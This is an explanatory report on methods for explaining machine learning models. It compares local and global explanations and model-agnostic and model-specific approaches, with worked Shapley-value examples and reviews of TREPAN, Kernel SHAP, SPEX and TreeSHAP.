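# Local and global explanations of machine learning models, and the cost of methods that work on any model

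## Kinds of explanation and what portability means

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained model and produces an account of its outputs that people can read. The model is a function that takes a list of features, or measured properties of a case (an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel), and returns a prediction such as a class, a probability or a score. Training sets the function's internal numbers so that its predictions fit example data. People can follow some trained models directly, because a short decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions and a linear model is a weighted sum. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, counts neural networks, support vector machines and all methods that pool many models into one as black boxes, because they don't show how their predictions are produced. The term is also used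 more loosely for any model that an outsider can query but not open, which would include a ten-line decision tree behind a bank's web form.

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes interpretability by design, where developers train only models that people can read, from post-hoc explanation, where someone applies a method to a model after training. Post-hoc methods differ in how much of the model they try to explain and in what information about it they require. Covering more of a model, or more kinds of model, is said to have drawbacks. A simple explanation of a whole model may leave out details that an explanation of one prediction would keep, and a method that works on any model cannot use properties specific to one. How serious these drawbacks are depends a good deal on the meaning of terms that the literature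 uses loosely, especially "portability" and "strength".

### Scope and access

Many post-hoc methods rely on a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate another model's outputs. The analyst feeds inputs to the original model, records the outputs, fits a small tree or a weighted sum to those pairs, and then interprets the simpler model instead. TREPAN, a method from 1996, fits a decision tree to imitate an entire neural network, while LIME fits a simple model to imitate the original model's behavior near a single input.

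A surrogate can fail in several ways, so it needs several measures. Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. It differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the truth, though the two constrain each other. If a model is right in 90 per cent of cases and its surrogate agrees with it in 95 per cent, the surrogate is right in at least 85 per cent, since at worst every disagreement falls on a case the model gets right. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the explanation is claimed to hold. Explanation complexity is the explanation's size, measured by the number of nodes in a tree, non-zero weights in a sum or rules in a list.

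Of these measures, only fidelity concerns agreement with the model. A surrogate can agree closely with a model that is often wrong, so an explanation of a bad credit model can be perfectly correct. Robnik-Šikonja treats the correctness of an explanation as independent of the correctness of the prediction, although he reports that in practice more accurate models have tended to yield better explanations.

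A local explanation accounts for one prediction, or for the model's behaviour close to one input. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all the inputs it is meant for. Regional explanations fall between the two in scope and hold for a stated subgroup of inputs. *Methods Overview* points out that applying a global method to part of the data can produce them. Methods also differ in their access to the model. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it applies to any model class (a family of models with the same structure, such as decision trees or neural networks). A model-specific method uses the internal structure of one class.

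Both model-agnostic and model-specific methods can be local or global, and *Methods Overview* gives examples of all four combinations. But the chapter divides only the model-agnostic methods into local and global, which may suggest that the distinction doesn't apply to model-specific ones.

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic | LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near one input | Permutation feature importance shuffles one feature's values across the data and records how much the model's error rises |
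| Model-specific | A saliency map uses a neural network's gradients to show how each pixel contributed to one prediction | Gini importance adds up, over the trees of a random forest, how well splits on a feature sort the cases by class |

An analyst can often change a method's scope, for example from local to global, without changing how much access to the model it needs. Robnik-Šikonja explains whole models by summing explanations of single instances over a representative sample, which requires no more knowledge of the model's internals than explaining one instance does.

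Some explanation methods are hard to extend to other kinds of model. One family explains a prediction by the partial derivatives of the prediction function at the input, so the function must be differentiable. Neural networks usually meet this requirement, but decision trees don't, because their output jumps from one value to another. Robnik-Šikonja describes fitting a smooth classifier that mimics the original and differentiating the mimic instead. This makes the method usable on trees, but it explains the mimic rather than the tree. If the two differ near the input, the derivatives don't accurately describe the tree's behaviour there. The example also shows that portability is a matter of degree, since a method can work on many model classes without working on all of them.

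### Portability from 1995 to 2018

A method's portability is the range of models it works on. The term dates from a time when people worried about neural networks as black boxes and wanted to explain them with sets of rules. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method for extracting rules from a network to 1988 and find many successors in the 1990s. By the middle of that decade there were enough methods to need classifying, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, proposed five criteria: expressive power, translucency, portability, rule quality and algorithmic complexity.

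Expressive power is the kind of rule a method can produce, such as plain if-then rules, fuzzy rules ("if income is high"), or rules of the form "if at least m of these n conditions hold". Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility, and consistency across training runs.

Translucency is how far the method uses the network's internals. The SUBSET algorithm, as Włodzisław Duch describes it in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, goes through the hidden and output units of the network, examines the weights on the connections coming into each, and searches for combinations of inputs that suffice to push the unit over its threshold. The 1995 taxonomy calls such methods decompositional. TREPAN, which treats the network as an oracle that answers queries, is pedagogical in the same vocabulary, and methods that mix the approaches are eclectic. SUBSET also shows why algorithmic complexity,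 the computing effort a method needs, has its place on the list. A unit with n incoming connections has 2ⁿ subsets of them to consider, which for 30 connections is already more than a billion. (Algorithmic complexity should not be confused with explanation complexity. A slow method may end in a single short rule.)

In this list, portability concerned network architectures and training regimes. A method had low portability if it worked only on networks built or trained with extraction in mind. Duch's summary of the criteria uses the phrase "specialized network training schemes" instead of "portability". One of his examples, RULEX, requires a special network in which each hidden unit responds to its own region of the data, and a training procedure that keeps some of the weights fixed. Another, BRAINNE, takes a network with M inputs and N outputs, widens it to M + N inputs, and retrains it before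 looking for rules. Neither method helps someone who wants to know what an ordinary, already trained network does. By the standard of 1995, a method that worked on every neural network but on no other kind of model would have been considered very portable.

The standard changed with the arrival of general methods that altered a model's inputs and observed its outputs, since these worked just as well on random forests or support vector machines. *Explaining Predictive Model Decisions*, an encyclopedia article on such methods, still refers readers to a review of explanation methods for neural networks, and the older vocabulary probably spread through reviews like this one. Other work deliberately extended the old scheme. *Extended Taxonomy of Rule Extraction Techniques and Assessment of KDRuleEx*, for example, starts from the observation that the 1995 taxonomy was designed with neural networks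 in mind.

The version now in common use goes back to Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec (2018), in *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*. As *Properties of Explanations*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, sets out their list, four of the five criteria survive as properties of explanation methods: expressive power, translucency, portability and algorithmic complexity. Rule quality has become a list of its own, for individual explanations of any form. Accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility are still there. The additions are

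- stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations),
- certainty (whether the explanation reflects how sure the model is),
- degree of importance (whether it shows which of its parts matter most),
- novelty (whether it reveals that a case lies far from the training data), and
- representativeness, which is coverage under another name.

Portability in this list is the range of machine-learning models with which a method can be used. The chapter gives methods that work only for recurrent neural networks as an example of low portability. A rule extractor that ran on every neural network would therefore rank high by the 1995 definition but well below the top by the 2018 one. Usage is still not settled. El Mekkaoui and colleagues liken portability in one place to the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods, and in another to the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific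 ones. The 1995 idea covered both a method's demands on training, which the first comparison captures, and its demands on architecture, which the second captures. In this report, portability always means the range of model classes to which an explanation method can be applied.

*Properties of Explanations* also ties portability to translucency. A method that uses none of the model's internals is more portable but has less information to build on. This is true, but more information does not guarantee a better explanation, and the argument leaves open how much of the extra information a given purpose needs.

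### Portable methods and portable findings

A portable method works on any model, but what it finds in one model may not be true of others. For example, permutation feature importance can be applied to both a random forest and a neural network. It may rank income first for the forest and age first for the network, and both rankings may be right, because the two models can rely on different features.

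Consistency is the property that bears on findings. The 1995 list already included it, defined as the extent to which networks from different training sessions yield equivalent rules. In the 2018 list, it means how similar the explanations are for models that are trained on the same task and make similar predictions. *Properties of Explanations* rightly calls consistency "somewhat tricky". Several models can predict about equally well while using different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect after the 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one killing. A method that returned the same explanation for each of these models would be wrong about at least one of them. High consistency is therefore desirable only when the models rely on similar relationships, and checking whether they do requires explanations that are faithful to each model.

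### A loan model with two features

A model small enough to check by hand helps keep these ideas apart. A lender scores applicants on two features. Feature a is +1 for a salaried applicant and −1 for a self-employed one. Feature b is +1 for a steady income and −1 for a variable one. The score is f = a·b, and the four possible applicants are equally likely. The salaried applicant with a steady income and the self-employed applicant with a variable income score +1, and the other two score −1. A lender might use this score if it trusts applications in which the two answers fit together.

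A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to a particular prediction. The simplest way to get the number is to hide the feature and see how the prediction changes. Robnik-Šikonja's method EXPLAIN replaces the hidden value with each value the feature can take, weights the resulting predictions by how common those values are, and subtracts their average from the original prediction. For example, the salaried applicant with a steady income scores +1. The average prediction is 0 when job type is hidden and also 0 when income is hidden, so each feature gets a contribution of 1. The two contributions add up to 2, even though the applicant's score is only 1 above the average.

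Robnik-Šikonja's own worked example has the same structure with more features. A class depends on the parity of three binary features, and a fourth is irrelevant. For an instance that a perfect model assigns to class 0 with probability 1, hiding any of the three lowers the probability to 0.5, and hiding the fourth changes nothing. EXPLAIN therefore identifies the right features, but their contributions add up to 1.5 for a prediction that is only 0.5 above the average. With an "or", EXPLAIN gives features too little credit. If a model approves whenever at least one of two conditions holds, and both hold, hiding either one doesn't change the prediction, so both get zero. He names disjunctions and redundant features as the weakness of hiding one feature at a time.

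The remedy is to consider every combination of known and hidden features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, do so with the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games and divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the features. Let v(S) be the expected prediction for an applicant when one knows only the features in the set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

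φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The difference on the right is the change in the expected prediction when i becomes known in addition to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φ(i) is feature i's average contribution over all orders in which the features can be revealed.

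For the loan model there are two orders, each with weight ½. With nothing known, the expected score is the average over the four applicants, so v(∅) = 0. With only job type known it is still 0, because half of the salaried applicants score +1 and half score −1, and the same holds for the self-employed. By the same reasoning v({b}) = 0. With both known, the expected score is the actual one, a·b. Therefore

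φ(a) = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (a·b − 0) = f/2

and φ(b) is f/2 as well. Revealed first, job type tells one nothing about the score; revealed second, it settles the score completely; the average of the two is half.

| Applicant | a | b | Score f | φ(a) | φ(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, steady income | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Salaried, variable income | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Self-employed, steady income | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
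| Self-employed, variable income | −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In every row the contributions now add up to the difference between the score and the average score, as Shapley values always do. In the parity example, each of the three relevant features would get ⅙, for a total of ½. In the "or" example, if each condition holds independently half of the time, each gets ⅛, which adds up to the difference between the average prediction of ¾ and the actual prediction of 1.

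The calculation relied on the two features being independent. If most salaried applicants had steady incomes, knowing that someone is salaried would already give some information about the score, and v({a}) would depend on whether the missing income is filled in with values from all applicants or only from salaried ones. When features are independent, the two choices give the same result.

*Methods Overview* notes that in a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its value times its coefficient, minus the average of that product over the data. Reading the model's internals therefore gives the same numbers as probing it from outside. For most other models, the exact Shapley sum takes a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko approximate the sum from random samples. For models built from decision trees, an algorithm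 called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid the exponential sum.

### Four meanings of a strong explanation

Someone who says that a global or portable method gives weaker explanations may mean that they are less faithful to the model, cover less of its behavior, reveal less about its mechanism, or are less useful to people. An explanation can do well in one of these respects and badly in another, even for a model as small as the lender's.

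When applied only to salaried applicants, the statement "the score equals b" predicts every score correctly but covers only half of all applicants. Applying it to everyone raises coverage to 100 per cent but lowers fidelity to 50 per cent, because every self-employed applicant gets the wrong score.

Insight into mechanism means knowing how the model arrives at its output. The formula a·b has full fidelity and coverage because it matches the lender's model on every applicant, but it doesn't show whether the lender's program multiplies two numbers or looks up one of four stored scores. The difference would matter if someone changed one of the stored scores, because the formula would then no longer match the program.

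Usefulness depends on who is asking and why, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. The size of an explanation is a common substitute, but it can mislead. Robnik-Šikonja reports a user study of decision trees in which comprehension depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf people needed to reach to answer a question, rather than on the number of nodes. *Properties of Explanations* mentions a more direct test, which is how well people can predict the model's behaviour after reading the explanation. Robnik-Šikonja also describes a study of breast cancer recurrence in which oncologists found Shapley-style explanations useful and agreed with the computed contributions. This is decent evidence that experts found the explanations acceptable, but weak evidence of fidelity, because a doctor can agree with a list of contributions that fits medical knowledge but misdescribes the model.

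The attributions in the loan table are exact in that they add up to each applicant's score. But an applicant who learns that being salaried counted +0.5 in her favour may well conclude that it would still help her if her income became variable, when it would count −0.5.

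## The case for methods that work on any model

Organisations tend to replace their prediction models. A lender may begin with a decision tree, move to a random forest, and later buy a neural network from a supplier who keeps its weights secret. If explanations depend on each model's structure, loan officers must learn a new kind with every change, and they may get none for the purchased network. Model-agnostic methods avoid both problems because they need only a model's inputs and outputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) builds on this convenience to argue more generally for keeping explanations separate from models.

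### Choosing, replacing and comparing models

Ribeiro and colleagues argue against training only models that people can read, because such models are less accurate on complicated tasks. A classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive must handle a huge vocabulary and combinations such as negation, and they doubt that a short list of rules could do this as accurately. With a model-agnostic method, developers can choose the most accurate model and explain it separately.

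Methods that work on any model can also fit the explanation to its reader. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently went through 29,050. Someone who trains a rule list has to limit its length beforehand, but someone who explains a black box can offer explanations of several lengths and measure how much less faithful to the model the shorter ones are. The explanation also doesn't have to use the model's own features. Many text models work on embeddings, which are unreadable lists of numbers that encode words, but a method that deletes words and records the change in output can explain that output in terms of the words.

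Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already made the argument about replacing models in 2010, and they added that a general method lets users compare models on the same case. In one of their tests, the correct class is 1 if the first two attributes are equal or the fifth is 1. Boosted decision trees learned this rule. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the attributes as independent given the class, missed the equality and misclassified the example being explained. The explanations gave each attribute's contribution in the same format for both models, so users could see that both had learned the role of the fifth attribute but only the boosted trees had learned the equality.

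Using the same format for every explanation can also hide differences between models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained how a logistic regression on single words and a recurrent neural network on sentence embeddings classified the sentence "This is not bad." Both explanations were bar charts of word weights. In the network's chart, "not" and "bad" each had a positive weight, although only the two words together had made the prediction positive. A reader could easily conclude that the network treats "bad" as positive on its own.

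The case for methods that work on any model is strongest when outsiders cannot inspect the model. Customers, auditors and researchers who can only send inputs to a commercial system and see its outputs cannot compute its gradients or read its weights, so they cannot use model-specific methods. Methods that work on any model still need informative outputs, because most attribution methods measure changes in a score or probability, and a service that returns only "yes" or "no" gives them much less to measure.

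Ribeiro and colleagues concede several points in favor of readable models. A complicated model may have no readable global explanation, and its local explanations can seem to contradict each other because a feature may play different roles in different cases. Some legal or ethical settings may demand exact explanations, which would rule out a black box that has only an approximate explanation. People can also build their feedback into a readable model more easily, while the feedback that had worked with model-agnostic explanations was mostly basic, such as removing a misleading feature. And sometimes a readable model with a few carefully chosen features is as accurate as a black box. This last concession matters most, because the freedom to choose any model has little benefit if a readable one predicts just as well. But a readable alternative doesn't help an outsider who has no say in which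 model the developer chose.

### TREPAN: a decision tree from queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, was an early demonstration that queries alone can produce a readable account of a whole network. A few earlier extraction methods also worked on ordinary trained networks, but they assumed that each hidden unit behaves like an on-off switch, and they typically produced too many rules for anyone to read. The paper's method, TREPAN, builds a decision tree without that assumption.

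1. **Labelling.** The network classifies all the training examples. TREPAN uses these classifications in place of the true ones, because the tree should imitate the network, mistakes included.

2. **Choosing where to grow.** Most tree learners of the time finished one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node with the most room for improvement, which it measures as reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40 per cent of cases reach one node, with a fidelity of 95 per cent, and 10 per cent reach another, with a fidelity of 70 per cent. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the less-visited node.

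3. **Querying the oracle.** Deep in a tree, few training examples remain, and an ordinary learner has to choose its splits on thin evidence. TREPAN makes up more cases. It draws a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, respects the conditions on the path from the root, and has the network classify the result. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before each split. Because it draws the features separately, some of these cases may be unrealistic.

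4. **Splitting.** TREPAN looks for a condition of the m-of-n type, such as "at least two of: salaried, no missed payments, owns a home". It starts from the single condition that best separates the network's classes. It then tries adding conditions, either leaving the threshold m as it is or raising it by one, and uses the quality of the separation to guide the search.

5. **Stopping.** A node becomes a leaf once further queries make it very likely that nearly all cases there belong to one class. In the experiments this meant 95 per cent confidence that the network puts at least 95 per cent of them in the same class. A separate limit on the number of internal nodes, set at 15, keeps the whole tree readable.

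Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 examples); finding promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (468); recognising protein-coding DNA (20,000); and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes (435). For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard algorithm, to train decision trees directly on the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
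|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. So a small tree can be more accurate when it is learned from a network than when it is learned from the raw data. Fidelity to the network varied more across tasks. On promoters, the tree disagreed with the network in one case out of seven and matched the true labels more often than it matched the network. The node counts also somewhat understate the size of TREPAN's trees, since an m-of-n split puts several conditions in one node. Counted by conditions, TREPAN's trees were much smaller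 than C4.5's for protein coding (36 against 155) but slightly or considerably larger for the other three tasks.

The networks were tiny by present standards. Each had at most one hidden layer, with 5, 10, 20 or 40 units. A network with 40 hidden units and four inputs for each of the 57 DNA positions in the promoter data would have about 9,200 weights. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small today, has nearly a million times as many. The results therefore don't show that a tree with 15 internal nodes could imitate a modern network on a modern task. Craven and Shavlik also say that TREPAN could explain other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. This follows from the design, because the algorithm needs only class labels, but their experiments covered only neural networks.

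### What a budget of queries buys

EXPLAIN, IME and Kernel SHAP query the model to explain a single prediction, and return one contribution per feature. They differ mainly in how many combinations of hidden features they test.

EXPLAIN hides one feature at a time, so it needs about one query for each value that each feature can take. For a numerical feature, it divides the range into intervals and tries the midpoint of each. Twenty features with five values each require about 100 queries. EXPLAIN has trouble with redundancy and "or", but Robnik-Šikonja reports that it and IME mostly produce similar explanations in practice. He suggests this is because the learning algorithm usually picks the stronger of two redundant features, so the finished model contains little redundancy. He recommends running both methods on a subsample and switching to EXPLAIN if they agree.

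IME, the method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, estimates Shapley values by sampling. To estimate one feature's contribution, it puts all the features in random order and picks a random case. It then makes two versions of that case. In both, the features that come before the feature of interest take their values from the instance being explained. The feature of interest also takes its value from that instance in the first version, but keeps its random value in the second. The method computes the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions, and the average of this difference over many samples approaches the Shapley value.

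The loan model shows how noisy this can be. For the salaried applicant with a steady income, each sample for job type is 2, 0 or −2, with probabilities of ⅜, ½ and ⅛. The average is 0.5, which matches the exact calculation.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep 99 per cent of the contributions within 0.01 of their true values, for predictions between 0 and 1. Each sample takes two queries. Actual models varied much less than the worst case. In tests on artificial data, about 1,000 samples per feature gave a reasonably small error, and more than 10,000 brought all contributions very close to the exact ones. For a medical data set with 13 features, their formula gives about 69,000 samples for the whole explanation of the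 hardest model, slightly more than the worst case for a single feature.

Computation time still grows with the number of features. On a laptop, most explanations took less than a minute, but one for a boosted naive Bayes model with 279 features took more than an hour.

Kernel SHAP gets more out of each query. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted linear regression. Each row of the regression stands for one set S of known features. The inputs are ones for the features in S and zeros for the rest, and the target is the expected prediction when only S is known. With n features, the row has the weight

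π(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) )

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. The weight is largest when almost all features are hidden or almost all are known. With 15 features, a row with one known feature weighs about 1,700 times as much as a row with seven. For the empty and the full set the weight is infinite, which forces the contributions to add up as Shapley values must.

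The result is exact if the regression includes all 2ⁿ sets, which is 32,768 sets for 15 features. Most sets carry little weight, so Kernel SHAP samples them with probabilities based on the weights, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains. The number of queries can exceed the number of sets, because estimating one expected prediction may require filling in the hidden features several times.

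Every row informs the estimates for all features, whereas each of IME's samples informs the estimate for only one. Lundberg and Lee compared the two approaches on a decision tree that used all of its 10 features and on another that used 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer evaluations of the model. This advantage has a good theoretical basis, but the published comparison tracks only one feature of one input for each tree, so it is weak evidence of how large the advantage is elsewhere. Lundberg and Lee ran Kernel SHAP with 50,000 samples for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels.

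### Large language models

The need for methods that work without access to a model's internals is more pressing for language models, because companies offer many of them only through an interface. Users can ask such a model to explain itself, but Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that the explanation is just another output, with the same limitations as the model's other outputs. Query-based attribution instead relies on measured changes in the output.

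However, methods that give each word one number handle interactions between words badly. In "Her acting never fails to impress", they assign positive contributions to "never" and "fails" separately. Older methods that look for interactions check every combination up to a chosen size, which limits them to about 20 features, while SPEX handles about 1,000.

It masks different subsets of the words in one input, records a score for each masked version, and fits a surrogate that predicts the score from the mask. The surrogate is a sum of terms, one for each set of words that matters. The loan model gives a small example. For the salaried applicant with a steady income, the expected score is 1 if both features are known and 0 otherwise. Let z(a) and z(b) be +1 for a known feature and −1 for a hidden one. Then

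v = ¼ · ( 1 + z(a) + z(b) + z(a)·z(b) )

The last term is the interaction between job type and income. The surrogate also contains the Shapley values. Here, twice the coefficient of z(a) gives job type's ½. (In larger models, sets of three, five or more features contribute as well.)

With n words there are 2ⁿ possible terms, so SPEX depends on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and the queries reveal only the sum in each bin. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large one. SPEX then alters the masks according to an error-correcting code, so that the sign of the large coefficient in such a bin flips in a pattern that identifies its set of words. With Kang and colleagues' settings, going from 100 to 1,000 words increases the number of queries by only about half.

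On film reviews and two question-answering data sets, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that ignore interactions between parts of the input. Kang and colleagues measured this on 10,000 random masks per input. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

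They also applied SPEX to a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and asked whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly chose "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley-based attributions traced the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggested to Kang and colleagues that the model might be overfitted to the original puzzle. This hypothesis is sensible and more specific than the one single-word attributions give, but one prompt can't establish what happened in training. The analysis needed the model's numerical score for the answer "true", which not every service provides.

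The main drawback of SPEX is the number of queries it needs. According to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, it takes about 20,000 to find interactions of up to five features among 100. In language models, when a set of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too, and their method uses this regularity. In 20 examples from two tasks, it held for more than 80 per cent of the subsets that lack one member. The loan formula has the same structure, since it includes both single features as well as their interaction. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns easily, so ProxySPEX fits them to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms are enough to match the full set of trees.

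Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four data sets, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, and about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a linear surrogate without interactions, which stopped improving as queries were added. It saved less time than queries, running roughly three times as fast as SPEX for one model and five times as fast for another, because fitting the trees also takes time. Explaining the prediction for one 512-word review still takes many queries, between about 9,200 and 36,900 at the query budgets they tested.

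Butler and colleagues left Shapley values out of this comparison because, in the earlier SPEX experiments, Shapley values predicted masked outputs worse than a constant would. They can divide up a prediction fairly but still approximate the model poorly. One likely reason for the poor results is that random masks hide about half of the words, and the Shapley weighting gives sets of about that size the least influence.

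In simulations, ProxySPEX's trees did worse when large groups of features interacted but their smaller subsets did not. Butler and colleagues also admit that interactions are harder to read than single contributions, and 200 terms are a lot to read for one prediction.

The evidence for both methods is still narrow. SPEX was tested on three main data sets and ProxySPEX on four. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose that an interpretation method should have to succeed on at least dozens of diverse tasks, as supervised learning algorithms did, and complain that most have been tested on only a handful. Yu also co-authored SPEX and ProxySPEX.

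## The case for explanations tied to one kind of model

People with access to a model's internals can avoid the many queries and the sampling noise of model-agnostic methods. They can use those internals, such as the branches of a decision tree or the gradients of a neural network, to compute directly what model-agnostic methods estimate from queries. Or they can train a model that is readable without a separate explanation. Either way, they give up a method that works on any model in the hope of getting explanations that match their own model more closely.

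### TreeSHAP

Shapley values are slow to compute because they require v(S), the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, for every set S. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed that they can be computed faster for decision trees. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, also works for random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many trees, because a feature's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its Shapley values for each tree.

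For a single set S, v(S) is easy to find by working down the tree from its root. If a node splits on a known feature, one follows the branch the case belongs to. If it splits on a hidden feature, one follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went down it. Repeating this for every set takes time proportional to T · L · M · 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features.

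TreeSHAP avoids the factor 2^M by going leaf by leaf instead of set by set. A leaf's weight in v(S) depends only on the features on the path from the root to that leaf, and a tree of depth D has at most D of them. A known feature sets this weight to zero unless the case takes the branch towards the leaf, while a hidden feature multiplies it by the share of training cases that took that branch. There are still up to 2^D sets per leaf, but the Shapley formula weights a set by its size alone, so the algorithm can pool sets of equal size and carry one total per size down the tree. At the leaf, it takes each feature out of the totals in turn to find that feature's contribution. This needs about D² steps per leaf, or T · L · D² in all.

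One model that Lundberg and colleagues explained predicts kidney failure from 333 features. It has 2,300 trees of depth 5 or less. No tree therefore has more than 32 leaves, so T · L · D² is less than 2 million, while 2^333 is a number with 101 digits.

In practice, though, query-based methods sample the sets instead of evaluating all of them. For the kidney data, Lundberg and colleagues estimate that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to get Shapley values with little noise, and more than three years to get interaction values, which assign a number to each pair of features. Two days is inconvenient but feasible, so the interaction values are the stronger argument for TreeSHAP here. Tree algorithms have also become faster since. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes a version that needs only about L · D steps per tree, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports a median speedup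 of 3.84 times over the original on 12 processor benchmarks.

### Two trees with the same outputs

TreeSHAP computes the sum over feature sets exactly, but someone still has to choose how to define v(S). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two variants. The path-dependent variant weights branches by their share of the training cases. The interventional variant fills in hidden features with values from a set of background cases, regardless of the known features' values. The two variants give different attributions when features are correlated.

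The loan model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants are salaried with a steady income, 20 per cent are self-employed with a variable income, and each of the two mixed groups makes up 10 per cent. The score is still a·b. A tree can compute it by splitting on job type first and income second, or the other way round, and each applicant gets the same score from both trees. The calculations below are for the self-employed applicant with a variable income, whose score is +1.

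| | Path-dependent, job type first | Path-dependent, income first | Interventional, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| v, job type known | 0.33 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| v, income known | −0.40 | 0.33 | −0.40 |
| v, both known | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value of job type | +0.57 | −0.17 | +0.20 |
| Shapley value of income | −0.17 | +0.57 | +0.20 |

When only job type is known, the job-first tree follows the self-employed branch. Two thirds of the applicants there have variable incomes, so the expected score is ⅓. The income-first tree averages over both income branches and gives −0.4. Job type therefore counts in the applicant's favour in one tree and against her in the other. The conditional definition, which fills in the hidden feature using only applicants who share the known one, also gives 0.20 for each feature, so the path-dependent values match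 neither definition.

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example, with scores on a different scale, to prove that the path-dependent variant can stay wrong even with unlimited data. Its leaves have the values 10 and −5, and one feature's path-dependent value is 4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other, while the interventional value is 1.5. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) found a similar pair of trees that rank the features differently. They point out that US lenders must tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent values, the factor a lender reports could depend on the order in which its tree splits on the features.

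This matters more for some datasets than for others. On California house prices, Liu and colleagues found that the path-dependent approximation put the importance of latitude 43 per cent below the value from their own estimator, which uses the interventional definition. On a set of baseball statistics, the two values differed by less than 5 per cent for most features. The example still counts against the view that looking further into a model gives better explanations, because the extra information was the order of the questions, which doesn't affect any prediction, and using it made the attribution worse.

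The interventional variant avoids this problem but brings back some sampling error, because it depends on the background cases. Its running time also grows with their number, and Liu and colleagues note that the standard software uses at most 100. In their experiments, using 50 or 100 background cases instead of the whole data set changed the importance of some features by 18 or 19 per cent. Newer algorithms make larger backgrounds practical. For the estimator of Liu and colleagues and the one in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the amount of computation grows with the sum of the cases explained and the background cases, rather than with their product. The method of Filom and colleagues needs no background cases for CatBoost models, whose trees apply the same test at every node of a given depth. It calculates interventional values from the proportions stored in the model during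 training.

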